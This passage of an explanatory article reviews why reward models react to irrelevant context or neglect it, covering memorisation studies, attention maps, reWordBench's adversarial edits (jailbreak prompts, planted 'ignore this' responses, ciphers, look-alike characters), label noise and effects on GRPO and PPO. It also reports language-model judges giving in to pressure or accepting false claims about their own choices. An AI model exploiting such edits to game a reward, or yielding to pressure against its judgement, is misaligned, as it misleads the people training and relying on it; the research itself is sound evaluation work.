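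Adding one short cue changed how often a model chose a given option by 15.0 percentage points on average. On two other benchmarks, one about social stereotypes and one about everyday dilemmas, the changes were 17.7 and 12.3 points. Running the same prompts again without the cue changed the results by 1.1 to 2.5 points, so random variation explains little of these changes.

Most of these cues were relevant. A user who writes "I personally would prefer to save" one group is saying what they want, and a claim about a survey is weak evidence of what people think. The researchers also ran controls with irrelevant sentences of similar grammar, and concluded that the effects did not come from wording alone. A sentence's content seems to matter more than its presence, though gibberish did shift some of Llama 3.3 70B's choices in the same audit.

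In one of the cues, the researchers told the model that it was a member of one of the groups. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' prefixes, except that the cue is part of the context. With reasoning turned off and no cue, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to save men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male made no difference, but when it was told that it was female, it saved the women 99% of the time. A test with only the male version would have found no sensitivity to gender.

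Some effects also went in the opposite direction to the cue, including 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the task about saving groups. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 chose the old over the young 42% of the time. It chose the young even more often when the user expressed a preference for saving the young, but also when the user expressed a preference for saving the old. If the researchers had tested only the preference for the young, GPT-5.2 would have seemed to be following the user's wishes.

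The same method would work on a reward model. An evaluator could score the same two responses twice, once with a user's opinion added to the conversation and once with the opposite opinion. If both opinions shift the ranking in the same direction, the model can't simply be scoring whichever response agrees with the user higher.

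## Why does training produce these errors?

The standard training loss does not rule out spurious sensitivity or context neglect, because most datasets include each pair of responses in only one context. The preference data and the base model (the language model that developers turn into a reward model) influence which errors appear. Some researchers also blame the way transformers spread attention over a long input, but the evidence for that is weaker.

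### Many rules fit the same labels

Mao and colleagues argue that there are far more possible responses than a dataset can hold, so different training examples usually contain different pairs. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin between the two responses' scores in each pair, and a model can do that from the responses alone.

Here is a toy dataset with four examples:

| Question | Preferred reply | Other reply |
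|---|---|---|
| How do I boil an egg? | Four steps with timings | "Put it in hot water." |
| How do I repot a fern? | Five steps | "Use a bigger pot." |
| Why is the sky blue? | A paragraph on scattered light | "Because of the air." |
| What causes tides? | A paragraph on the Moon's pull | "The Moon does it." |

Three hypothetical reward models each follow a different simple rule, giving 2 points to the reply the rule favours and 0 to the other. All three get every example in the dataset right with a margin of 2, so each has a loss of log(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.127, per example. Their scores differ only in contexts that the dataset doesn't contain.

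| Rule | Training loss | Egg question plus "in one sentence, please" | Egg question after a chat about football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the longer reply | 0.127 | Wrong | Right |
| Favour the longer reply unless the user asks for a short one | 0.127 | Right | Right |
| Favour the longer reply unless someone mentions football | 0.127 | Wrong | Wrong |

Always favouring the longer reply is context neglect, and the football rule adds spurious sensitivity. The loss can't distinguish either from the sensible rule.

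Every sentence in the context changes the network's hidden states a little, so a sentence about football can shift the scores even though training is unlikely to produce a rule about football from these examples. The loss discourages a differential shift only if similar sentences occur in the training data. It never discourages a common shift, which has no effect on the loss, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves.

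A fifth example would show the error in a model that always favours the longer reply. This example would add the request for one sentence to the egg question, keep the same two replies and reverse the label. No model that ignores the question could then rank both egg examples correctly. If its margin for the pair is m, its combined loss on the two examples is −log sigmoid(m) − log sigmoid(−m), which has a minimum of 1.386 at m = 0, where the model is guessing. The football rule would still fit the examples if it also allowed for requests for short replies, and ruling it out would take an example with football in it.

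All this shows what a model could learn from the loss in the worst case, but real models do better. The small model that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained with this loss clearly distinguished right prompts from wrong ones. One reason may be that features of the responses don't predict every label. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of preferred responses are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. To get the other 20% right, it has to use the prompt, find other features of the responses or memorise the examples.

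### What reward models memorise

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measures how much reward models rely on memory. For each preference pair, it compares models trained on the pair with models trained without it. If the first group gives the human choice an average probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.40, the pair's memorisation score is 0.55. A high score means the label didn't follow from the general rules the models had learned.

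They used two datasets:

- **PRISM** has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries. In the first turn of each conversation, people rated up to four responses from a pool of 21 chatbots.
- **Community Alignment** has 137,000 pairs in its English subset, from about 770 people in India and the United States. A single model wrote all the responses.

For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times, on different subsets of users. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. They then described each response with 84 automatically labelled features, added the datasets' own records about users and chatbots, and trained a small network to predict the memorisation scores.

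The table shows the average size of each group's contribution to those predictions, and how much of the variation in memorisation the group explains by itself. Contributions are comparable only within a dataset.

| Group of features | PRISM, contribution | PRISM, explained alone | Community Alignment, contribution | Community Alignment, explained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote the response | 0.45 | 2% | – | – |
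| Strength of the human preference | 0.25 | 21% | 0.47 | 24% |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 1% | 0.11 | 0% |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.13 | 0% | 0.04 | 15% |
| Facts about the user | 0.06 | 7% | 0.19 | 19% |
| Sycophancy | 0.03 | 4% | 0.01 | 2% |

In PRISM, the reward models learned to favour particular chatbots, in roughly the same order as people did. When a usually unpopular chatbot had written the better response, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs but only moderately worse on pairs from their training data. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models associate a chatbot's style with quality and memorise the exceptions. The loss allows this kind of shortcut, which relies only on the responses. But the chatbot's identity alone explains 2% of the variation in memorisation, so its large contribution depends on how the small network combines it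 with other features.

Similarly, the models did well on unseen pairs when people had preferred the longer or more complex response, but had to memorise pairs where people had preferred the simpler response or a refusal. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs typically had very short preferred responses, some of only one word. Whether a one-word answer is best usually depends on the question, so a model that made better use of the context might not have needed to memorise these labels.

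The sycophancy results are more surprising. The models did worse on unseen pairs when only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question. If they had learned a general rule that favours such responses, these pairs should have been easy.

In both datasets, models tend to memorise a pair more when the human preference is stronger. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only the difficult ones. They suggest that widening the margin on easy pairs is a safe way to lower the loss. For example, raising a margin from 2 to 4 cuts a pair's loss from 0.127 to 0.018 without changing the ranking. In PRISM, though, they built the strength of the preference into the training loss, so some of the effect comes from their set-up.

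### Does the model recognise how researchers recruited a user?

Verhoeven and colleagues also report that the models memorised an artefact of data collection. In Community Alignment, the models did badly on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education, and memorisation was high for these users. The models never received users' education levels, and the researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics. But nearly all of these users came from a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers infer that the models memorised this difference in recruitment through the users' prompts and preferences.

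If so, the models would be using hints in the context about who is speaking, but the results don't require that explanation. Verhoeven and colleagues held out some users at a time, so the training data still included other people from the same round. A model that had learned to recognise the second round and its typical preferences should have done well on the held-out users. These users' labels may instead have been harder to predict, perhaps because the users disagreed with one another more. A model can memorise unpredictable labels without recognising anything about the people who gave them.

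Memorisation is probably also higher than in normal training. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs peaked after the first. After the third, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. In a smaller check, a model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results and memorised slightly more, but they didn't test the larger sizes common in practice.

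Most of the features in the study describe the responses, and nobody edited the conversations. The study is therefore better evidence about what models use instead of context than about why an irrelevant sentence changes a score.

### Relevant text tends to come late

A model may also learn to neglect early turns because of where useful information appears in the training data. Dou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which segments were relevant in HH-RLHF conversations with more than 300 tokens of context. The segments it judged relevant were concentrated near the end, in both the training and validation data.

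A model trained on such data could do well by relying mostly on the latest message, because ignoring an earlier one would seldom cause an error. That could explain why Dou and colleagues' model gave gaming laptops a high score when the user had asked for an office laptop several turns earlier.

The explanation is plausible, but Dou and colleagues didn't test it by training a second model on data with the relevant text spread evenly. They say building such a dataset would be expensive and often impractical. A smaller experiment could be to move the same requirement to an earlier turn in half of the training conversations and compare the resulting models.

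If the explanation is right, a model that gives little weight to early turns should also be less affected when those turns are irrelevant. An unrelated remark should therefore distort its judgements more in the latest message than at the start of the conversation.

### Where the attention goes

Dou and colleagues also blame attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. At each layer, every token receives a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it. The layer computes the weights by comparing a list of numbers from the current token, called its query q, with a list from each available token i, called its key kᵢ:

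weight on token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / (sum of the same expression over all available tokens)

Here d is the length of the lists. If the comparisons for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others.

Dou and colleagues mapped the attention weights in their HH-RLHF reward model. Much of the attention was on the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of the context, and only a little was on the context itself. They take this as evidence that the model neglects context.

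But the response received little attention too. The table shows sums of the weights in their map for three of the seven layer groups and for the average of all seven.

| Layers | Special tokens | Context | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 66% | 22% | 13% |
| 5–8 | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| 25–28 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Average of all layers | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The context received 15% of the attention on average, which probably doesn't mean that the model neglects it. The response received only 10%, so by the same standard the model would neglect the response too, and a model that neglected both could hardly agree with 72% of human labels. The context may be longer than the response, though, so each of its tokens could still get less attention.

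Dou and colleagues also compared pairs that the model ranked correctly and incorrectly on a separate benchmark, RMB. They report that the model paid more attention to the context when it was right. Their maps can't show this, because the weights in each add up to about 100% across the context. They show only how attention was distributed within it. The first fifth of the context received about 26% of that attention when the model was right and 17% when it was wrong, while the last tenth received 16% and 20% respectively. Correct rankings therefore coincided with a larger share of attention to early text, but the two sets of conversations may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

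### Why attention weights don't settle the cause

A large weight can have a small effect, because it multiplies another list of numbers from the token, called its value. A weight of 0.4 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.04, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 3 contributes 0.3.

By the later layers, a token's position also holds information from other tokens. For this reason, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) warns against treating attention to a position as attention to the original word. For example, the marker at the end of the context comes between the conversation and the response, so its hidden state can contain a summary of everything the user and assistant have written. Attention to that marker could therefore be indirect attention to the context.

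Researchers have long debated how much attention weights explain. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different patterns of attention could produce equivalent predictions, and that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of how much each input mattered. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter later froze the weights so that every token received equal attention, and that on some datasets the models did about as well as before.

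Attention weights are still somewhat informative. The survey also cites Serrano and Smith, who found that the most heavily weighted tokens generally influenced the output more than the least weighted ones. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that earlier formal arguments against attention as an explanation were wrong, and that an "efficient" part of the attention matrix has a causal role in tasks that need context. But a map of the raw weights doesn't separate that part from the rest. Changing the text and measuring the margin is a more direct test of influence.

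### Does attention fade along the sequence?

In *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue for a more specific fault in the architecture. They think the causal mask, which prevents tokens from using information that comes after them, makes the model rely too much on the end of the sequence. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, divided each combined prompt and response into ten stages, and added up the attention from start to finish. The total grew fairly steadily when the model ranked a pair correctly, but jumped in the later stages when it ranked a pair wrongly.

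The causal mask alone doesn't explain these errors, because the final token, which determines the score, can still use everything before it. But the mask does prevent the network from processing the context in light of the response. When the network processes "I mainly use it for work", it has no information about whether the response recommends an office laptop or a gaming one, so it has to compare the context with the response later, at the response's tokens. This may make some judgements harder, but Zang and colleagues didn't compare otherwise identical models with and without the mask.

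They also deleted the text from the start, in stages. Accuracy held up until about 80% was gone, then fell sharply. This experiment is similar to Dou and colleagues' masking experiment and has the same problem, because the latest user message comes late in the text. Here the deletions also reach the response, so the last ones remove part of the text the model is supposed to judge.

Zang and colleagues also point out that the standard reward model can't compare two responses word by word, because it scores each one separately. But both responses have the same context, so separate scoring alone doesn't explain why an irrelevant sentence in that context would favour one of them.

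### What the base model brings

Reward models start out as language models, so some of their tendencies may predate the preference data. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was an early attempt to look for such tendencies, in a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a hidden state into a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it, and they can remove the feature to see how the score changes.

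Some features, such as those for "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses, lowered the score, while others, such as those for "No problem!" after "Thank you" and for telling the user "You're right", raised it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score. Removing the "I don't know" feature caused a differential shift in one pair, raising the preferred response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and leaving the rejected response's score unchanged. But removing features often closed only part of a score gap, so these features don't fully explain the model's behaviour. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest margins, and the custom test prompts were short.

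The study suggests that reward models mostly reuse features from pretraining, but calls this an "unsubstantiated hypothesis". The preference data can explain at least part of the result. In the HH-RLHF training set, a reader counted 940 examples where "https://" appeared only in the rejected response and 199 where it appeared only in the preferred one. The base model may already have been able to recognise web addresses, and the preference data may have taught the reward model to give them lower scores.

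Later work gives some support to the idea that useful features exist before reward training. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences using features from an existing chat model, Gemma 2 9B, and a single scoring layer. On questions about truthfulness, four of the ten most important features concerned whether a statement is correct. But Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so these features may not have come from pretraining. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features inside a reward model, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses sparse autoencoders to correct unstable rankings, but finding a feature in a finished model doesn't show where it came from.

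*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of inheritance. Ten reward models scored possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

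To test whether the base model was responsible, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stabilised without closing. In further runs, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

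This is good evidence that a base model can affect a reward model's preferences, but the experiment didn't add irrelevant context. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment with identity prefixes, the base models also started with different preferences, but training on SHP made those preferences similar. One possible reason is that SHP contains a consistent signal about personal openings, whereas ordinary preference data contains little evidence about whether "love" is a better answer than "freedom". The base model's tendencies would then persist mainly where the labels provide little signal. Reactions to irrelevant context could be an example, because few datasets repeat the same pair of responses with and without an unrelated sentence.

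## How much agreement with human labels is lost?

The measured loss of agreement ranges from zero to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the reward model and the edit. Adversarial edits cause the largest losses. Even when the loss is small, many rankings may have reversed, because reversals that correct the model's disagreements with human labels offset those that create new ones.

### Losses and gains cancel

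Suppose a reward model agrees with the human label on 800 of 1,000 preference pairs. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the conversation then flips 60 of those 800 from right to wrong, and 45 of the other 200 from wrong to right. The model now agrees with 800 − 60 + 45 = 785 labels. Agreement has fallen by only 1.5 points, from 80% to 78.5%, although 105 judgements (10.5%) have changed.

The two agreement figures alone don't determine the number of flips. A fall of 1.5 points could come from as few as 15 flips, all from right to wrong, or as many as 415, if all 200 wrong pairs became right and 215 right ones became wrong. The flip rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.5% to 41.5%.

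The net change in agreement is also hard to distinguish from chance. Its standard error is about √105 / 1,000, or 1 point, so the 95% interval runs from a gain of about half a point to a loss of about 3.5 points. An evaluator who looked only at agreement might conclude that the sentence had no effect.

This happens with real reward models too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF and found that randomly swapping 10% of the training labels lowered agreement by 0.9 points but flipped 11% of the model's preferences. The cause was bad labels rather than irrelevant context, and retraining alone may account for some of the flips, but the numbers look similar to those in the example.

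### Close pairs flip first

A preference flips when the change in context moves the margin past zero, so pairs with small margins are the most vulnerable. Suppose an irrelevant sentence shifts every margin by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the model's predicted probabilities are accurate, so that with a margin of 0.5 it picks the human-preferred response 62% of the time. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, 1,000 pairs at each margin would change as follows:

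| Margin before | Right before | Total flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 525 | 421 | 221 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 622 | 159 | 99 | 60 | 3.9 points |
| 1.0 | 731 | 23 | 17 | 6 | 1.1 points |
| 2.0 | 881 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

At a margin of 0.1, the model's preference flips on 42% of pairs, but agreement with human labels falls by only about 2 points because the model was already barely better than guessing on these pairs.

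This cancellation depends on the shifts going in random directions. An edit that consistently favours the worse response produces few gains in agreement to offset the losses, and a strong one can also reverse preferences that had large margins.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they added irrelevant text to questions for language models. Accuracy tended to change more on questions the model had been more uncertain about beforehand, but uncertainty didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. The link is fairly weak. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change fell from 0.66 to 0.21 when they estimated the two from separate samples.

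The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. If reward models behave the same way, evaluators can't use one list of fragile pairs for every model.

### What reWordBench measured

The broadest test of reward models is reWordBench, by Wu and colleagues. They took pairs from RewardBench, applied 28 kinds of edit that should not change which response is better, and compared the models' accuracy before and after. RewardBench's labels mostly record which response is correct, so the drops in accuracy are losses of agreement with checked answers rather than with people's votes.

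The paper uses ten models chosen from the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven are scalar reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three are language models that act as judges, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The final version adds GPT-4o.

Fifteen of the edits change both the prompt and the responses. The table shows how eight of them changed accuracy, in percentage points, across the original ten models.

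| Edit to prompt and responses | Average change | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | −0.1 | −2.1 | +3.6 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −1.3 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| Empty phrases such as "and true is true" | −1.6 | −7.0 | +12.9 |
| One random word deleted from each text | −1.9 | −4.4 | +0.7 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped in half the words | −6.8 | −17.2 | +4.8 |
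| Paraphrase by a language model | −12.1 | −15.6 | −7.9 |
| Translation to Spanish and back, five times | −14.0 | −20.7 | −5.2 |
| Letters replaced by look-alike characters | −30.4 | −39.0 | −19.8 |

Look-alike characters reduced agreement the most in this table. This edit replaces, for instance, a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic one, which looks the same to a reader but is encoded as a different character. Seven of the ten models lost more than 30 points, and all ten ended between 51% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o lost only 9 points. The edit could hardly change people's preferences, since they can't see it. Few ordinary conversations contain such text, although errors in scanned documents can produce it.

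Paraphrasing and translation produce more natural text, but they don't guarantee the same meaning, so some of those losses may be legitimate.

The gains in accuracy also show that irrelevant context changes rankings. Adding meaningless phrases raised QRM's accuracy by 12.9 points, so it must have flipped at least 12.9% of the model's rankings. The gain could be this large because QRM started at only 70.6%, with many wrong rankings that could become right.

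The edits also change how the models rank by accuracy. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate of the seven after 18 of the 28 edits.

### Changes to the prompt alone

Eight of the edits leave both responses alone and change only the prompt. These bear most directly on context.

| Edit to the prompt only | Average change | Worst model | Best model |
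|---|---|---|---|
| Better response copied before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | −17.2 | −42.8 | −2.7 |
| The same, copied after the prompt | −11.2 | −29.1 | +1.5 |
| Prompt in a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places | −22.3 | −64.3 | −4.7 |
| Prompt in a cipher that shifts letters by 2 places | −26.3 | −72.6 | −7.4 |
| Four jailbreak prompts, averaged for each model | −12.0 | −53.6 | +3.4 |

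None of these resembles an unrelated remark from a user. The first two may mainly test whether a model penalises copying from the prompt. The ciphers hide relevant context rather than adding irrelevant context, so a model that can't decode the question can reasonably be expected to do worse.

With the 2-place cipher, nine of the ten models still chose the right response in 59 to 80% of pairs. Some may have partly decoded the prompt, but many of RewardBench's pairs can probably be judged correctly from the responses alone. The tenth model, the 8-billion-parameter GRM, fell to 19.3%. A model that ignored the unreadable prompt and judged only the responses would be unlikely to do so much worse than guessing, so the cipher, or the instructions that came with it, seems to have made GRM favour worse responses.

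The jailbreak prompts are long instructions to play a character that never refuses, followed by a harmful request. RewardBench counts the refusal as the better response whatever the instructions. On one of these prompts, the agreement of Self-taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter judge, with the labels fell from 90.6% to 8.2%, while that of a smaller judge from Skywork rose from 91.4% to 95.9%. A change of context alone can therefore reverse at least 82% of one model's rankings without lowering another's overall agreement. But a jailbreak is designed to change behaviour, so neither result is much evidence of how small talk affects these models.

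### Changes to the response alone

The remaining five edits change only the responses. The best-known result comes from RewardBench's mathematics questions, where the correct response always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model fell from 95.3% to 72.7%. In general, the reward models' scores fell for correct solutions and rose for wrong ones, which is a differential shift.

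The original accuracy of 95.3% is probably too high, because the format indicated the correct answer. After the swap, the format indicated the wrong answer, so the 72.7% is probably too low. Accuracy with both answers in the same format would likely fall between the two.

On the Python questions, the size of the loss depended heavily on whether both programs got the same edit. When each line of the better program ended in the comment "# bad" and each line of the worse one in "# good", all ten models lost between 35 and 86 points. With "# bad" on both programs, the changes ranged from a loss of 19.5 points to a gain of 22. Kumar and colleagues' identity prefixes also did far more damage when added to one response than to both. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* likewise edits the two responses differently, adding a warning to the better one and a reassurance to the worse one. Both responses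 always share the same context, so losses from edits that differ between the responses are a poor guide to the effects of context.

### Asking people about the edited responses

reWordBench assumes that people's preferences survive each edit. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked people instead. They took responses to single questions and used a language model to add one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. To keep other differences small, they used *RATE*'s method of comparing two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided the label.

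Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose lists about as often, so this wasn't a bias.

On jargon, the models and the human majority disagreed on more than half of the pairs. If they had chosen the jargon version at the same rates but independently of each other, they would have disagreed on about 48%. Besides choosing jargon too often, the models therefore showed no sign of choosing it on the pairs where people did.

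The human majority is an unreliable standard for some features, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate among three voters that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The rate can't fall below 67%, and random votes between two options would average 75%. It was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for agreement with the user. The comparison with random votes is only rough, because voters could also answer "tie". Still, a reward model that disagrees with such a majority on one pair hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

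The overall rates are more trustworthy. If people had been choosing at random, they would have picked the longer version about half the time rather than a third. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers cast those votes themselves.

All of these edits change the response, and none of the conversations has an earlier turn, so the results don't measure sensitivity to context.

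### Are people any more stable?

People's judgements also depend on how much of the conversation they see. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, used 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Crowdworkers rated one response from each conversation for relevance (yes or no) and usefulness (three levels). They saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation, depending on the version of the task. In another version, they saw only the current exchange and the user's first request for a film or statement of taste.

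The table shows how well annotators agreed with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Earlier conversation shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

More history helped annotators agree on relevance, but the full history lowered their agreement on usefulness. Siro and colleagues suggest that the history sometimes conflicted with the user's next message, which annotators also saw when rating usefulness. For example, a user might say they would watch a film after earlier saying they had already seen it.

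The labels also changed. With no history, annotators rated more responses as relevant and useful, apparently because they had no grounds for marking them down. Only 61% of responses got the same relevance label with no history as with full history, and only 15% got the same usefulness label, which is low even for a three-level scale.

Most of this isn't annotator error, because the user had said in earlier turns what kind of film they wanted. Nobody tested unrelated history. The study is also small, and each response accounts for about 2.5 percentage points, so the order of the kappas is uncertain. Annotators rated single responses rather than choosing between two. If missing history raised all their ratings equally, their preferences might not change.

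But the study does suggest a problem for preference data. If annotators skim a long conversation, their labels reflect less context than the reward model receives. A model that ignored the early turns could then match the labels better than one that used them correctly.

In Wu's study, fifty people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, or that people forgot them quickly. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because a normal annotation task would already have recorded the original choice. The participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a more useful measure of label quality.

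Language models aren't an obvious replacement. Wu had fifteen of them choose a response and give reasons, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33% of cases. When Wu instead stated their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, thirteen models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. A single remark can thus reverse a judge's verdict without adding any information about the responses.

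### What noisy labels do to the measured loss

Random errors in the labels make a loss of agreement look smaller than it is. Let a be the share of pairs on which the model matches people's true preference, and e the share of labels that are wrong at random. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If irrelevant context lowers a, then:

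measured loss = (1 − 2e) × true loss

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a 10-point fall in true agreement, from 90% to 80%, appears as a 6-point fall in measured agreement, from 74% to 68%. If half of the labels were wrong, the fall would not appear.

For HH-RLHF, the correction could be large. Researchers at Anthropic, which created the dataset, agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups made random errors independently and at the same rate, each would be wrong about 25% of the time, and measured losses would be about half of the true ones. Dou and colleagues' model lost 3.5 points without the first 90% of the context, so its true loss would be about 7 points. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be wrong 37% of the time, and the true loss would be about 13 points. These figures are only illustrative, because much of the disagreement probably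 reflects real differences of opinion rather than mistakes.

Wrong labels don't affect the total flip rate, because counting how many rankings change requires no labels. Labels are needed only to decide which flips made the ranking worse. In the example at the start of this section, 10.5% of the judgements changed regardless of how many of the 1,000 labels were wrong, but wrong labels could make the split into 60 losses and 45 gains inaccurate.

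Real label errors are probably not spread evenly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training loss in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the content and on how the two responses compare. If errors are most common when two responses are similar in quality, they will be concentrated in many of the same close pairs that irrelevant context flips most easily. The measured loss of agreement would then shrink by more than the formula predicts, because flipping a pair on which people are evenly split does not change agreement on average.

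Errors in close pairs also seem to do more harm during training. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of training pairs with the smallest margins, 40% of the resulting model's preferences flipped. Swapping the labels of the 30% with the largest margins flipped only 23%.

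## Do the errors reach the model trained on the reward?

Errors can reach the trained model, depending on how developers use the scores. A shift that affects all responses to a prompt similarly mostly cancels when developers compare those responses, but it can change which examples survive when they filter data across prompts. A shift that differs between responses can have an effect in either case. The most direct experiment on whether such errors reach the trained model used one that the researchers had planted.

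### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.0. Adding an unrelated earlier turn to the conversation changes these scores.

In best-of-n sampling, only the winner matters. In reinforcement learning, every response counts. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts each score into an advantage. A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) gives the formula:

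advantage of response i = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + δ)

Here δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

| Effect of the unrelated turn | Scores of A, B, C, D | Average | Advantages of A, B, C, D | Best-of-4 winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.31, 0.53, −0.53, −1.31 | A |
| Lowers all by 1.0 | 1.0, 0.4, −0.4, −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.31, 0.53, −0.53, −1.31 | A |
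| Lowers A by 1.0 and the others by 0.2 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.73, 1.10, −0.37, −1.46 | B |

The common shift changes the average by the same amount as each score, so the advantages stay the same. The differential shift makes B the winner and doubles its advantage. It also changes the advantages of C and D, although their scores move by the same amount as B's.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small errors. If four equally good responses all score 1.00, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If irrelevant context raises one score to 1.04, that response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the score had risen to 5.00.

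The effect on the policy also depends on whether the shifts in reward are consistent. If a chat about football makes the reward model score long replies higher for some questions and short replies higher for others, the updates partly cancel and mostly add noise. If the chat always raises the scores of short replies, the policy can learn to reply briefly after chats about football, because its input includes the chat too.

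### PPO's learned baseline

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, subtracts a predicted score instead of a group average. A second network, the value function V, predicts the score that the policy's response will get. In the simplest case, the advantage is r(x, y) − V(x).

If an unrelated turn lowers all scores by 1.0 and V predicts the drop, the drop cancels out and the advantages stay the same. If V stays at 1.0, the four advantages in the example become 0, −0.6, −1.4 and −2.0, so training discourages nearly every response, including good ones.

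Adding the same constant to every response's score doesn't change the expected update. That update is the sum of r(y)∇π(y) over all possible responses, where r(y) is the score of response y, π(y) is its probability, and ∇π(y) is the gradient of that probability. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and the constant cancels out. In a real update the cancellation is only approximate, because the update uses only a few sampled responses and PPO limits how far it can go.

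Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that PPO can make different updates for two reward models that differ only by an offset for each prompt, if the value function V starts out the same. V can learn an offset that is predictable from the context, but the proof doesn't cover how quickly. Their method, P3O, uses the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the offset cancels immediately. GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons on HH-RLHF. However, P3O also has no value function and updates on whole responses rather than token by token, so the result doesn't show how much harm the offsets did.

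### Filtering across prompts

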